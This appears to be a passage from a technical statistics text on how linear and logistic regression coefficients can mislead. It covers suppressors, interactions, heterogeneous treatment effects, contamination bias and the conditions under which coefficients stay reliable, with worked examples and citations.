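$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_{02} - r_{01}\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2} = \frac{0 - 0.400 \times 0.707}{1 - 0.5} = -0.566,$$

where $r_{01}$ and $r_{02}$ are the inputs' correlations with the rating and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. One way to get these numbers is to let the first input be $(s+d)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of a signal $s$ that is related to the rating and a nuisance $d$ that is not. The second input is $d$ alone. The weighted sum of the inputs is then $0.566\,s$, because the negative weight removes the nuisance from the first input. The second input says nothing about the rating by itself, but including it doubles the share of variance explained, from 16 to 32 per cent. Psychologists call such an input a suppressor.

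A weaker version of the same effect can reverse the sign of an input's coefficient. The formula turns negative when $r_{02}$ is smaller than $r_{01}r_{12}$, which can happen at modest correlations. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses suppression to explain one of its results on how phrase frequency and predictability relate to language models' internal representations. The variance inflation factor, the usual warning sign for correlated inputs, was only 1.10 in that analysis, about the same as in the paper's other analyses. With two inputs, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between them. The factor depends only on how the inputs are related to each other, so it can't show which coefficients are at risk.

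Hoffman warned that the second coefficient would be −0.566 even if the judge had never seen the second input. This is correct for the given correlations, because the formula uses nothing else. However, a judge who saw only the first input and applied a linear rule to it would not produce these correlations. The rating would correlate 0.283 with the second input, and the second coefficient would be zero. The warning therefore applies mainly when judges have information that the analyst has not recorded and that helps them identify the signal.

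To solve this, Hoffman multiplied each coefficient by the input's correlation with the rating and divided by the share of variance explained. This gives relative weights of 1 and 0, which fit the idea that an input uncorrelated with the rating should get no credit. But if the judge saw both inputs and marked people down for the second, a relative weight of 0 would hide that influence.

### Reading weights as locations

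Neuroscientists met the same problem when they began to predict what a person was doing or seeing from many measurements of brain activity at once. They often took a large weight on a measurement channel to mean that the corresponding part of the brain was involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that a surgeon who relied on this assumption could cut in the wrong place. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1, which are equally large even though only the first channel contains the signal.

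In their second example, a channel with no information about the task gets twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. The factor of two depends on the channels' units. In standardised units, the uninformative channel's weight is only about 0.43 times the other's. When one of two inputs is uncorrelated with the output, this ratio equals the size of the correlation between the inputs, so it cannot exceed 1. The uninformative input's standardised weight can still be large, but only if the inputs are strongly correlated.

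Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model combines the measurements to estimate the signal, as a regression or a classifier does. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in each measurement. The weights of a backward model have to amplify the signal and cancel noise at the same time, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of these it is doing. For a linear model with one output, the corresponding forward weights are proportional to

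$$a = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{y}),$$

the covariance of each input with the model's prediction $\hat{y}$. In the heartbeat example, this gives the second channel zero. With least squares, $a$ also equals each input's covariance with the output itself, so the transformation amounts to examining the inputs one at a time. The original weights have the same interpretation only if the inputs are uncorrelated.

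To test this, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which a signal, a stronger distractor and random noise overlapped. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. The transformed weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers also put large weights on a corner of the map where there was no signal, consistently enough that the weights would have been significant in a statistical test. These weights help cancel the distractor, so they aren't a sign that the estimation went wrong.

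Later work has found the same problem beyond linear models. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, find it in additive models, which replace each coefficient with a curve. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, find it in linear surrogates fitted around single cases. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether removing the correlations among inputs before fitting solves the problem. It reports that, of the methods it tried on a two-input example, only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

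Looking at inputs one at a time can miss their influence. If two independent inputs are each −1 or 1 and the output is their product, neither is correlated with the output, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that one-at-a-time measures are insufficient for this reason and argue that a better measure requires knowledge of what causes what. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose, and neither affects the other. With their numbers, a linear regression of diabetes on glucose and carbohydrates would lower the predicted risk by about 7 percentage points for every 10 units of carbohydrate. This coefficient correctly describes how a doctor who sees a high glucose reading should become less worried on learning that the patient ate a large breakfast, even though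 breakfast does not protect against diabetes.

### True of the function, misleading about association

The false coefficient on $T$ and the coefficient on a suppressor are opposite problems. $T$ has a correlation of 0.82 with the output even though the regression function does not depend on it once $X$ is known, whereas a suppressor is uncorrelated with the output even though the regression function depends on it. Adding $X^2$ to the first regression reduces the coefficient on $T$ to zero, but no added non-linear term removes a suppressor's weight, because the correct regression function includes that weight. The transformation proposed by Haufe and colleagues does not fix the false coefficient on $T$, since it would still attribute all the influence to $T$ and none to $X$.

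For a program that computes $x_1 - x_2$, the coefficient of −1 on $x_2$ faithfully describes the effect of editing only that entry, but not the effect of a change in the world that alters both entries. If a patient's heartbeat gets stronger, both channels rise together and the program's answer stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use this to question what it means for a model to "use" an input. They also note that a common test of explanations, which removes an input and checks whether predictions get worse, counts a suppressor as important. The predictions do need the suppressor, but the test doesn't show whether the suppressor is related to the output.

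*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither reading is better in general. It compares attributions that follow the model with attributions that follow the correlations in the data, and finds that the first work better for credit risk and the second for biological discovery. The same seems true of coefficients. Someone who wants to know how to change a program's answer needs the coefficient, while someone looking for genes related to a disease needs to know which inputs are associated with it.

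The choice is delicate when the input is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Suppose that a hiring test scores one group five points too low, that the groups are equally able, and that a program adds five points for members of that group. A regression on the program's scores gives a coefficient of 5 on group membership, and changing group membership on a form changes the score by 5. The program's scores are still unrelated to group, because the coefficient cancels the bias in the test. If the test were fair, the same coefficient would give the group a five-point advantage. The coefficient describes the program correctly in both cases, and only data on how the test relates to ability and group can show which case applies.

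## How interactions are averaged into single coefficients

The simplest interaction is an output that equals the product of two inputs, $Y = X_1X_2$. The slope in $X_1$ is then $X_2$, so it differs from case to case, but a linear regression on the two inputs still returns one coefficient for each. If the inputs are independent, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, rewriting the product shows what these coefficients are:

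$$X_1X_2 = -m_1m_2 + m_2X_1 + m_1X_2 + (X_1-m_1)(X_2-m_2).$$

The last term has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with both inputs, so least squares leaves it in the residual. The coefficient on $X_1$ is therefore $m_2$, the average slope in $X_1$, and the coefficient on $X_2$ is $m_1$.

When the output is $X_1X_2$ and the inputs are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, each coefficient is 1/2. For a case with $X_2 = 0.1$, the coefficient on $X_1$ is five times the true slope of 0.1. If the inputs instead take the values −1 and 1 equally often, both coefficients are zero, even though the inputs jointly determine the output and changing the sign of either one always changes the sign of the output. The coefficient on $X_1$ is zero because the slope in $X_1$ is 1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, which averages to zero. The same is true for $X_2$.

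As with a curve, the coefficient depends on the distribution of an input, but here it is the other input. If $X_2$ ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the coefficient on $X_1$ would rise from 1/2 to 3/2, with no change in $X_1$ or in the rule.

### Product terms and centring

Analysts who suspect an interaction often add the product $X_1X_2$ as an input and fit $b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + b_3X_1X_2$. The slope in $X_1$ is then $b_1 + b_3X_2$, so $b_1$ is the slope when $X_2 = 0$, even if no such case exists.

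Suppose the manager who rates job applicants gives 10 points, plus 2 for each year of experience, 3 for each certificate, and the product of years and certificates. The coefficient on years is 2, which is the value of a year to an applicant with no certificates. If an analyst subtracts the pool's average of 1 from each applicant's certificate count, the coefficient on years becomes 3, the value of a year to an applicant with one certificate. The product term keeps its coefficient of 1, and every applicant's predicted rating stays the same. In general, subtracting $c$ from $X_2$ changes $b_1$ to $b_1 + b_3c$, so unless $b_3$ is zero, an analyst can give $b_1$ any value by choosing $c$.

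When the inputs are coded as −1 and 1, the regression with a product term gives coefficients of 0 for each input and 1 for their product. If the analyst codes the same inputs as 0 and 1, the coefficients become −2, −2 and 4. Each −2 correctly gives the effect of switching one input on while the other is off, but the same switch raises the output by 2 when the other is on.

Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, recommend centring the second input at its mean, because the coefficient on the first input then equals that input's average effect over all cases. When the second input is a group label, analysts usually leave one label out of the regression, and without centring, the coefficient on the first input is its effect in the omitted group.

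### Unequal effects across groups

Many regressions contain no product terms, although the effects they estimate probably differ between groups. Take an input that records whether a person received some treatment, and suppose the regression also includes an indicator for each group. Partialling out subtracts the group's treated share $p$ from each person's treatment, which leaves $1-p$ for a treated person and $-p$ for an untreated one. The average square of what remains is $p(1-p)$, and this determines how much each group counts:

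$$\beta = \frac{\sum_g s_g\,p_g(1-p_g)\,\tau_g}{\sum_g s_g\,p_g(1-p_g)}.$$

Here $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of all cases and $\tau_g$ is the treatment effect in that group. Two equal-sized groups are enough to show the consequence.

| Group | Share treated | Effect | $p(1-p)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 74% |
| Second | 0.1 | 5 | 0.09 | 26% |

The coefficient is $(0.25 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 5)/0.34$, about 2.06, while the plain average of the two effects is 3.

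*Empirical Strategies in Labor Economics* (Angrist and Krueger, 1999) derives the same kind of average for inputs that come in amounts, such as years of schooling. Groups in which schooling varies most get the most weight. If the effect is also non-linear, a version of Yitzhaki's weights applies within each group. The result again requires the average of the input to be linear in the controls, which is always true when every group has its own indicator. A group in which everybody or nobody receives the treatment gets no weight. A World Bank blog post illustrates this with a regression of productivity on pregnancy that controls for sex. Because no men are pregnant, only the women affect the coefficient on pregnancy.

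*Effect estimates are almost always "local." So what?* discusses work by the political scientists Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii (2015), who distinguish the nominal sample, which researchers collect, from the effective sample, which is the same cases with the regression's weights applied. One of their examples is a study of how regime type affects foreign investment in 114 countries. Just 12 of the countries carry 51 per cent of the weight, and 32 carry 90 per cent, because the controls leave little unexplained variation in regime type in the rest. Adding controls to guard against confounding may therefore narrow the set of countries that the estimate describes. In a second example, the controls hardly predict the treatment, and the two samples look much alike.

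Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, instead expresses the coefficient as a weighted average of the average effects on the treated and the untreated. The more people are treated, the less weight the effect on the treated gets. In the table above, 30 per cent of cases are treated. The average effect is 1.67 for the treated and 3.57 for the untreated, and the regression puts 79 per cent of its weight on the effect on the treated. When few people are treated, the regression is fitted mostly to the untreated, whose outcomes indicate what would have happened to the treated without treatment. The coefficient therefore comes close to the effect on the treated.

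Słoczyński applies this to data on a US job-training programme, in which participants made up 1.1 per cent of the sample and the rest came from a general population survey. The coefficient, if read as an average effect, means that training raised annual earnings by 794 dollars. A regression with all the interactions estimates the effect at 796 dollars for participants, −4,996 for everybody else and −4,930 on average. The coefficient is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect on participants, but not of the effect on anybody else. The negative figures are extrapolated from a few very disadvantaged people to ordinary workers, so their size is not very reliable, though ordinary workers could plausibly lose earnings by giving up time for training.

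The same thing happens in *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), which estimates the pay premium for remote work from 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. About 13 per cent of the postings are remote, but they get 81 per cent of the weight in the coefficient. The estimated premium is 0.14 log points (about 15 per cent) for remote jobs and 0.21 (about 23 per cent) for on-site jobs, so the coefficient understates what on-site jobs would gain from becoming remote. When Farahat had a language model label the postings, it missed 55 per cent of the remote ones, mostly better-paid jobs, and the coefficient fell to 0.086, compared with 0.14 after correction. The missed postings also made the remote group look smaller, which gave it even more weight.

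Hazlett and Shinkre regard such weights as a symptom of misspecification. In one of their simulations, seven equally large groups are numbered −3 to 3, and the treatment's effect is three times the group's number, so the average effect is zero. The treatment reaches 10 per cent of people in the groups below zero and 50 per cent in the others. A regression that includes the group number as a single linear control gave an average coefficient of about 2.02 over 500 samples of 1,000 people. Weighting the group effects by $p(1-p)$ would give 2.27. The two figures differ because the treated share jumps at zero instead of rising linearly, so the linear adjustment is imperfect as well. Adding a centred product term brought the average estimate to 0.005.

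The regression gives the most weight to the groups that contain the most informative comparisons. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) shows that no other weighted average of the groups' effects can be estimated more precisely if the noise is equally strong everywhere. That is a good reason to use the regression's weights when the effects are similar, or when a group has too few treated people for its own estimate.

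### Several treatments at once

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that this defence fails when one regression contains several treatments. Each coefficient can then include part of the other treatments' effects, which they call contamination bias. Their example is a simplified version of Project STAR with two schools of equal size. Project STAR was an experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned kindergarten pupils to a regular class, a small class or a regular class with a teaching aide.

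| School | Regular class | Small class | Aide | Effect of small class | Effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0 | 1 |

Small classes have no effect on anyone, and assignment within each school is random, yet a regression on the two treatments and a school indicator gives small classes a coefficient of −0.47.

Partialling out explains the false effect. The regression first predicts who is in a small class from the school and the aide indicator. A pupil with an aide is never in a small class, so the right prediction for these pupils is 0 in both schools. But a linear formula has to lower the prediction for an aide by the same amount in both schools, so it predicts −0.2 for these pupils in the first school and 0.2 in the second. Pupils with an aide in the second school therefore appear to have received less of the small-class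 treatment than predicted. They also score higher because of the aide, so the regression associates small classes with lower scores. The electricity example had the same problem, since linear adjustment failed there because one input was a non-linear function of the other.

The bias disappears if the aide's effect is the same in both schools, or if its variation is unrelated to the treatment shares. In the real STAR data, effects varied widely between schools, with standard deviations of 10.9 percentile points for small classes and 9.1 for aides. But contamination contributed only 0.16 points to the small-class coefficient of 5.31, because the treatment shares differed only moderately between schools. In the worst case, the relationship between the schools' effects and those shares could have made the contribution about 1.65 points in either direction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed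 nine studies and found no evidence of contamination in the six experiments. They found significant contamination in two of the three observational studies of racial disparities, where the controls predicted group membership much more strongly.

### Curvature that looks like an interaction

A regression with a product term can also report an interaction that does not exist. Let $X$ and $Z$ be standard normal inputs with correlation $r$, and let the output be $X^2$, so $Z$ plays no part. The product $XZ$ is uncorrelated with $X$ and $Z$ themselves, and its coefficient is

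$$b_3 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X^2, XZ)}{\mathrm{Var}(XZ)} = \frac{2r}{1+r^2}.$$

When $X$ and $Z$ have a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient on their product is 0.8, which implies that the effect of $X$ rises by 0.8 for every unit increase in $Z$. The coefficient isn't zero because the product resembles the omitted $X^2$ term when $X$ and $Z$ rise and fall together. If the analyst adds $X^2$ to the regression, the coefficient on the product drops to zero.

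Since the false coefficient does not shrink as the sample grows, a larger sample makes it more likely to pass a significance test. Simonsohn, in *Interacting With Curves*, reports that the false-positive rate can reach 100 per cent in realistic situations, and that the estimated effects of one input at chosen values of the other can reliably have the wrong sign. Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) trace such interactions to any statistical dependence between inputs combined with a curved effect of any shape, so checking that the inputs are uncorrelated is not enough. In the electricity example, $T$ was $X^2$ plus noise, so it depended on $X$ but was uncorrelated with it. If the output were $X^3$, a regression on $X$, $T$ and their product would give the product a coefficient of 0.86.

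In 2019, Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu warned that one input's effect need not change at a constant rate as another input rises. They proposed sorting the second input into bins and estimating the first input's effect separately in each. Simonsohn objects on the blog Data Colada that this method still fits a straight line within each bin. Narrower bins would not help in the example with $X^2$, because a line fitted to $X^2$ has a slope of 1 among cases with $Z = 1$, where $X$ averages 0.5, and a slope of −1 among cases with $Z = -1$.

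*A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025) counters that Simonsohn never clearly defines the causal quantity of interest, and that the critiques fail once it is defined. Serrano-Serrat (2026) notes that researchers may want to compare the average effects of $X$ in groups as they are, or its effects in different groups at the same value of $X$. In the example, the average slope is 1 among cases with $Z = 1$ and −1 among cases with $Z = -1$, because the first group is higher up the curve. At any fixed $X$, the slopes are identical. An official deciding which group would gain most from a little more $X$ needs the first comparison. But "interaction" usually suggests that $Z$ alters the effect of $X$, and Simonsohn's objection holds for that claim.

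### Logistic regression and probabilities

When the output is a yes or no, analysts often use logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve to get the probability $p$ of a yes. The inputs' effects add up in the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. On the probability scale, each input's effect depends on the values of all the others, even without a product term.

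Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, imagine two borrowers, Alice and Bob, who learn that an input has a coefficient of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. Increasing that input by one unit multiplies any borrower's odds of default by 5. This raises Alice's risk from 10 to 35.7 per cent and Bob's from 25 to 62.5 per cent, so only Bob crosses the 50 per cent threshold into the high-risk class. The table extends the example to two inputs that each have this coefficient.

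| Starting risk | After one change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.7% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 96.2% |

In the first row, the second change adds more than the first (38 percentage points against 26), so the inputs seem to reinforce each other. In the second row it adds less (13 against 33), so they seem to weaken each other's effects. For small changes in a model without a product term, the interaction on the probability scale is $\beta_1\beta_2\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which changes sign at a probability of one half.

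Even when an analyst includes a product term, its coefficient therefore does not measure the interaction in probabilities. Ai and Norton made this point to economists in 2003, after finding that none of 72 articles published between 1980 and 1999 had interpreted the coefficient correctly. The sociologist Mize later found that 50 of 53 articles reviewed from the *American Sociological Review* between 2004 and 2016 relied on the product term alone to decide whether an interaction was significant.

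The coefficients are still correct for log-odds, which is enough for a researcher who cares about odds. But few people can convert log-odds to probabilities in their heads. In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that skilled users could not reliably reproduce the output of small logistic models from the coefficients. They propose replacing the S-shaped curve with three straight pieces, so that one more unit adds 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob. This is easier to use, but it overstates the change that the original model gives Alice and understates Bob's.

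### Average effects and majorities

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two invented candidates, products or policies whose attributes the researcher draws at random. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes. If the attributes are drawn independently, a linear regression of choices on attributes estimates this effect. The effect is averaged over the other attributes and over respondents, so each coefficient includes both interactions between attributes and interactions between attributes and respondents.

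The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik argue that this average can indicate the opposite of what a majority prefers, because it combines how many people favour an attribute with how much it matters to them. Suppose five voters choose between two candidates, each of whose sex and party are set by separate fair coin flips. Three voters always choose party A over party B and prefer a man if the parties are the same. The other two always choose a woman over a man and consider party only if the sexes are the same. If the candidates are identical, each voter chooses either one with probability one half.

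For each of the first three voters, sex matters only when the candidates' parties match, which happens in half of contests, so making a candidate a woman lowers the chance that they vote for her by 25 percentage points on average. For each of the other two, it raises the chance by 50 points. The average effect is $(3 \times -25 + 2 \times 50)/5 = 5$ points in favour of women, although three of the five voters would choose a man over an otherwise identical woman.

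Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto reply that the average is the right quantity for studying elections, because it gives the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote. This holds in the example, where women get 5 points more of the vote on average. But being a woman also lowers a candidate's chance of winning by 25 points, because the first three voters always agree and form a majority. The coefficient is faithful for vote shares but misleading about majorities and victories. Even the result for vote shares depends on which contests the experiment includes. In a primary, where both candidates belong to the same party, the same five voters would give women 10 points less of the vote than men.

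## Conditions under which coefficients remain reliable

The strongest claim a coefficient can support is a magnitude, the amount by which the output changes per unit of the input. A ratio is a weaker claim, for example that one input counts twice as much per unit as another, and a sign gives only the direction. Prediction is the least demanding use, since the fitted line needs no conditions to predict new cases from the same population as well, on average, as any line can. Which of these readings is safe depends on the shape of the regression function, the distribution of the inputs, or both. None of the conditions below removes confounding, so with data about the world they support conclusions about the regression function, which may differ from the effect of an intervention.

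### A linear or nearly linear truth

If the regression function is linear, a coefficient gives the effect of any change in its input, for every case. In *Models as Approximations — Part II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a regression quantity well specified if its value does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. Least-squares slopes meet this standard if and only if the regression function is linear. The noise need not be normal or equally strong everywhere. They add that no real data set fully meets the standard, so the practical question is how far it falls short.

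A coefficient is also reliable when the curve is nearly straight over the range of the data. If the input runs evenly from 1 to 1.1, the slope of $x^2$ runs from 2 to 2.2 and the coefficient is 2.1, which is within 5 per cent of the slope for every case. But a narrow range makes the estimate less precise. With the same noise and number of cases, an input with a tenth of the spread gives a standard error ten times as large, and offsetting that takes a hundred times as many cases.

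With several inputs, a nearly straight surface is not quite enough. Write the regression function as a linear function with slopes $b_j$ plus a curved remainder $R$, and let $\tilde X_j$ be the part of input $j$ that the other inputs do not linearly predict. Partialling out then gives

$$|\beta_j - b_j| \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{sd}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(\tilde X_j)},$$

where sd is the standard deviation. A small remainder can therefore still do damage if the inputs are so strongly correlated that little of $X_j$ is left over.

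### Independent inputs and saturated controls

If the output is a sum of separate curves, $f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2)$, and the inputs are independent, then $f_2(X_2)$ is uncorrelated with $X_1$. The coefficient on $X_1$ is therefore the same as in a regression of $f_1(X_1)$ on $X_1$ alone. It is an average of the slopes of $f_1$ with Yitzhaki's weights, and it doesn't depend on the shape of $f_2$ or the distribution of $X_2$.

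If the effects interact, independence still helps, but the coefficient depends on the mix of the other inputs. Experimenters get independence by drawing the inputs at random, or by using a factorial design, which includes every combination of levels equally often. Suppose the manager's rule gives 10 points, plus 2 per year, 3 per certificate, and the number of years times the number of certificates. An analyst submits four invented forms, covering every combination of 0 or 1 year and 0 or 1 certificate, and gets ratings of 10, 12, 13 and 16. The coefficient on years is 2.5, the exact average of the 2 points that a year adds without a certificate and the 3 points it adds with one. If a tenth of the forms, chosen at random, listed a certificate, the coefficient would be 2.1, which is the correct average for that mix.

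Inputs in observational data are seldom independent, but analysts can sometimes get close to the same result when the controls take only a few values. They can use a saturated regression, which includes a separate indicator for every combination of control values. As with group indicators, this meets Kunievsky's condition on relations among inputs, and the coefficient is a variance-weighted average of the slopes within the combinations. Such weights give the most precise estimate of treatment effects when the noise is equally strong everywhere, and Kunievsky shows that they do the same for average slopes. This interpretation applies only to the input of interest, and saturation quickly becomes impractical, since four yes-or-no controls have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024.

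### Jointly normal inputs

When the inputs are jointly normal, each coefficient equals the unweighted average slope across all cases, even if the inputs are correlated and their effects curve and interact. This follows from Stein's lemma, for which statisticians usually cite *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Stein, 1981).

Let $p(x)$ be the joint density of the inputs, with mean $m$ and variance matrix $\Sigma$. Differentiating a normal density multiplies it by a linear function of $x$:

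$$\nabla p(x) = -\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)\,p(x).$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the list of slopes, one for each input. Substituting this into the formula for the coefficients and integrating by parts gives

$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \int \Sigma^{-1}(x-m)\,\mu(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int \mu(x)\,\nabla p(x)\,dx = \int \nabla\mu(x)\,p(x)\,dx = E[\nabla\mu(X)].$$

The boundary terms vanish because the normal density falls towards zero faster than any ordinary regression function grows. For example, let $X$ and $Z$ be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the output be $X^3$. The coefficient on $X$ is 3, which is the average of $3X^2$, and the coefficient on $Z$ is 0, so the regression assigns none of the influence of $X$ to $Z$.

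The second integral, $-\int \mu(x)\,\nabla p(x)\,dx$, does not involve the slope of $\mu$, so it makes sense even if $\mu$ has jumps. It is the rate at which the average output changes when every case's input shifts slightly. If applicants' experience were normally distributed, the coefficient for the manager's five-year bonus would equal the average effect of a small shift in experience, but with evenly spread experience it was 1.5 times that effect.

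Joint normality restricts how the inputs relate to each other, as well as how each is distributed. In the electricity example, $X$ was normal but $T$ was $X^2$ plus noise. Rescaling $T$ to be normal would not have made the two jointly normal, because the average of $T$ would still have followed a U-shaped curve in $X$.

### One weighted sum through an unknown curve

Suppose a lender adds up an applicant's characteristics with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability of approval through a curve that nobody outside knows. This is a single-index model:

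$$\mu(X) = f(u), \qquad u = \alpha_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_pX_p.$$

Doubling all the weights and stretching the curve to match would leave every output unchanged, so only the ratios of the weights have a definite value. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, say these ratios measure how far one input can substitute for another. They credit Brillinger (1977, 1982) with finding that ordinary least squares can recover the ratios even when the curve is unknown.

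For jointly normal inputs, this follows from Stein's lemma. The slope in input $j$ is $f'(u)\,\alpha_j$, so every coefficient is its true weight times the same number, the average of $f'(u)$. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), need less than normality. They require that the average of the inputs at each value of $u$ be a linear function of $u$. Because the output depends on the inputs only through $u$, replacing the inputs by these averages does not change their covariance with the output. The averages lie on a line with slope $\Sigma\alpha/\mathrm{Var}(u)$, so

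$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \Sigma\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}, \qquad \beta = \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

The common factor is the coefficient from a regression of the output on $u$ alone. Inputs meet the condition if they are elliptically distributed, meaning that the contours of their joint density are ellipses with the same shape and centre. Normal distributions are elliptical, and so are some with much heavier tails.

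Li and Duan prove the result for many other methods, including generalised linear models such as logistic regression. With elliptical inputs and enough data, logistic regression therefore still gives the right ratios between weights when the true curve has another shape. Under the same conditions, tests of whether a weight is zero also remain valid after a rescaling.

In the first of three examples, the output is $\Phi(2a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal inputs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The slope of $\Phi$ is the normal density. Since $2a+b$ has variance 5, the average slope is $1/\sqrt{2\pi \times 6}$, or about 0.163. Multiplying this by the weights 2 and 1 gives regression coefficients of about 0.326 for $a$ and 0.163 for $b$, which keep the 2-to-1 ratio of the weights. Their magnitudes are averages that fit few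 cases, since the slope in $a$ is about 0.80 when $2a+b=0$ and 0.009 when $2a+b=3$.

If the output is instead $(2a+b)^2$, with the same inputs, the average slopes are proportional to the mean of $2a+b$, which is zero. Both coefficients are therefore zero, and their ratio is undefined. In a sample of 1,000, the estimates would scatter around zero with standard errors of about 0.46 and 0.30, so their ratio would be noise. If $a$ had a mean of 1, the coefficients would be 8 and 4, in the same 2:1 ratio as the weights in $2a+b$.

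In *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016) tested cases between these two examples, using the curve $kz^4 + z^3/k$ and ten correlated normal inputs. When $k$ is small, the rising cubic term dominates and least squares recovers the weights well. When $k$ is large, the curve is almost symmetric and the estimates are poor. A curve that rises throughout avoids this problem because the common factor is always positive.

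The third output is $(a+b)^3$, where $a$ is $-1$ or 1 with equal probability and $b$ is standard normal and independent of $a$. The weights are equal, but the coefficients are

$$\beta_a = E[a(a+b)^3] = 1 + 3 = 4, \qquad \beta_b = E[b(a+b)^3] = 3 + 3 = 6.$$

The plain average slope is 6 for both inputs. The coefficient on $b$ is also 6 because $b$ is normal and independent of $a$. The coefficient on $a$ is 4 because the regression can only compare $a=-1$ with $a=1$, where the average outputs are −4 and 4. Averaged over $b$, the output rises less steeply between these two values of $a$ than at either of them. Li and Duan's condition fails because the average of $a$ at a given sum $u$ is $\tanh u$, a curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

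The coefficient of 4 exactly describes the effect of switching $a$, but concluding that $b$ has 1.5 times the weight of $a$ would be a mistake. Two-valued inputs can distort ratios even more severely. If $a$ and $b$ are both −1 or 1, then $(2a+b)^3$ equals $14a + 13b$ in all four combinations. The coefficients are almost equal, even though $a$ has twice the weight of $b$ inside the cube. The same problem arises in experiments that mix yes-or-no attributes with graded ones if researchers want the weights behind a curved response.

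Duan and Li bound the error in the ratios when the condition fails slightly. In large samples, the weights are nearly correct, up to a scale factor, as long as the non-linearity in the average inputs at each $u$ is small compared with $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the regression explains. Their bound is tight, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

### When the sign is safe

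With one input, a monotone effect (one that never changes direction) guarantees the sign, as Yitzhaki's weights already imply. A second proof compares pairs of cases. Draw two cases independently, with inputs $X$ and $X'$. If $f$ never falls, the case with the higher input has at least as high an average output, so

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, f(X)) = E\big[(X'-X)\,(f(X')-f(X))\big] \ge 0.$$

Balabdaoui and Thanei use this argument for the weighted sum $u$. The argument does not hold for a single input among several, because two cases that differ in one input usually differ in the others too.

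For example, suppose the manager now awards 3 points times the square of an applicant's years of experience, plus 1 point per certificate.

| Years | Certificates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |

Among applicants with equal experience, each additional certificate raises the rating by one point, but the regression gives certificates a coefficient of −1/3 and years a coefficient of 8. Certificates rise steeply in the first year and then level off, so applicants with one year have more certificates than a straight line predicts. Their ratings are also lower than a straight line in years predicts, because the reward for experience accelerates. These low ratings coincide with extra certificates, which pulls the certificate coefficient down. The curved remainder is small, with a standard deviation of 1.4 compared with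 6.2 for the ratings. But the part of certificates that years do not linearly predict has a standard deviation of only 0.87, so the inequality given earlier allows an error of up to 1.6 in the certificate coefficient, and the actual error is 1.33.

If an input's effect is monotone, its coefficient has the correct sign when the input is independent of the others, the controls are saturated, or the inputs are jointly normal. In each case, the coefficient is an average of slopes with no negative weights. In a single-index model with elliptical inputs, a rising curve gives every coefficient the same sign as its true weight. In *Seven Deadly Sins of Contemporary Quantitative Political Analysis*, Schrodt (2010) contrasts experiments, where researchers can vary inputs separately, with political data, where several theories each suggest closely related inputs. He complains that regressions on such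 inputs quite frequently produce a sign opposite to that of the direct effect.

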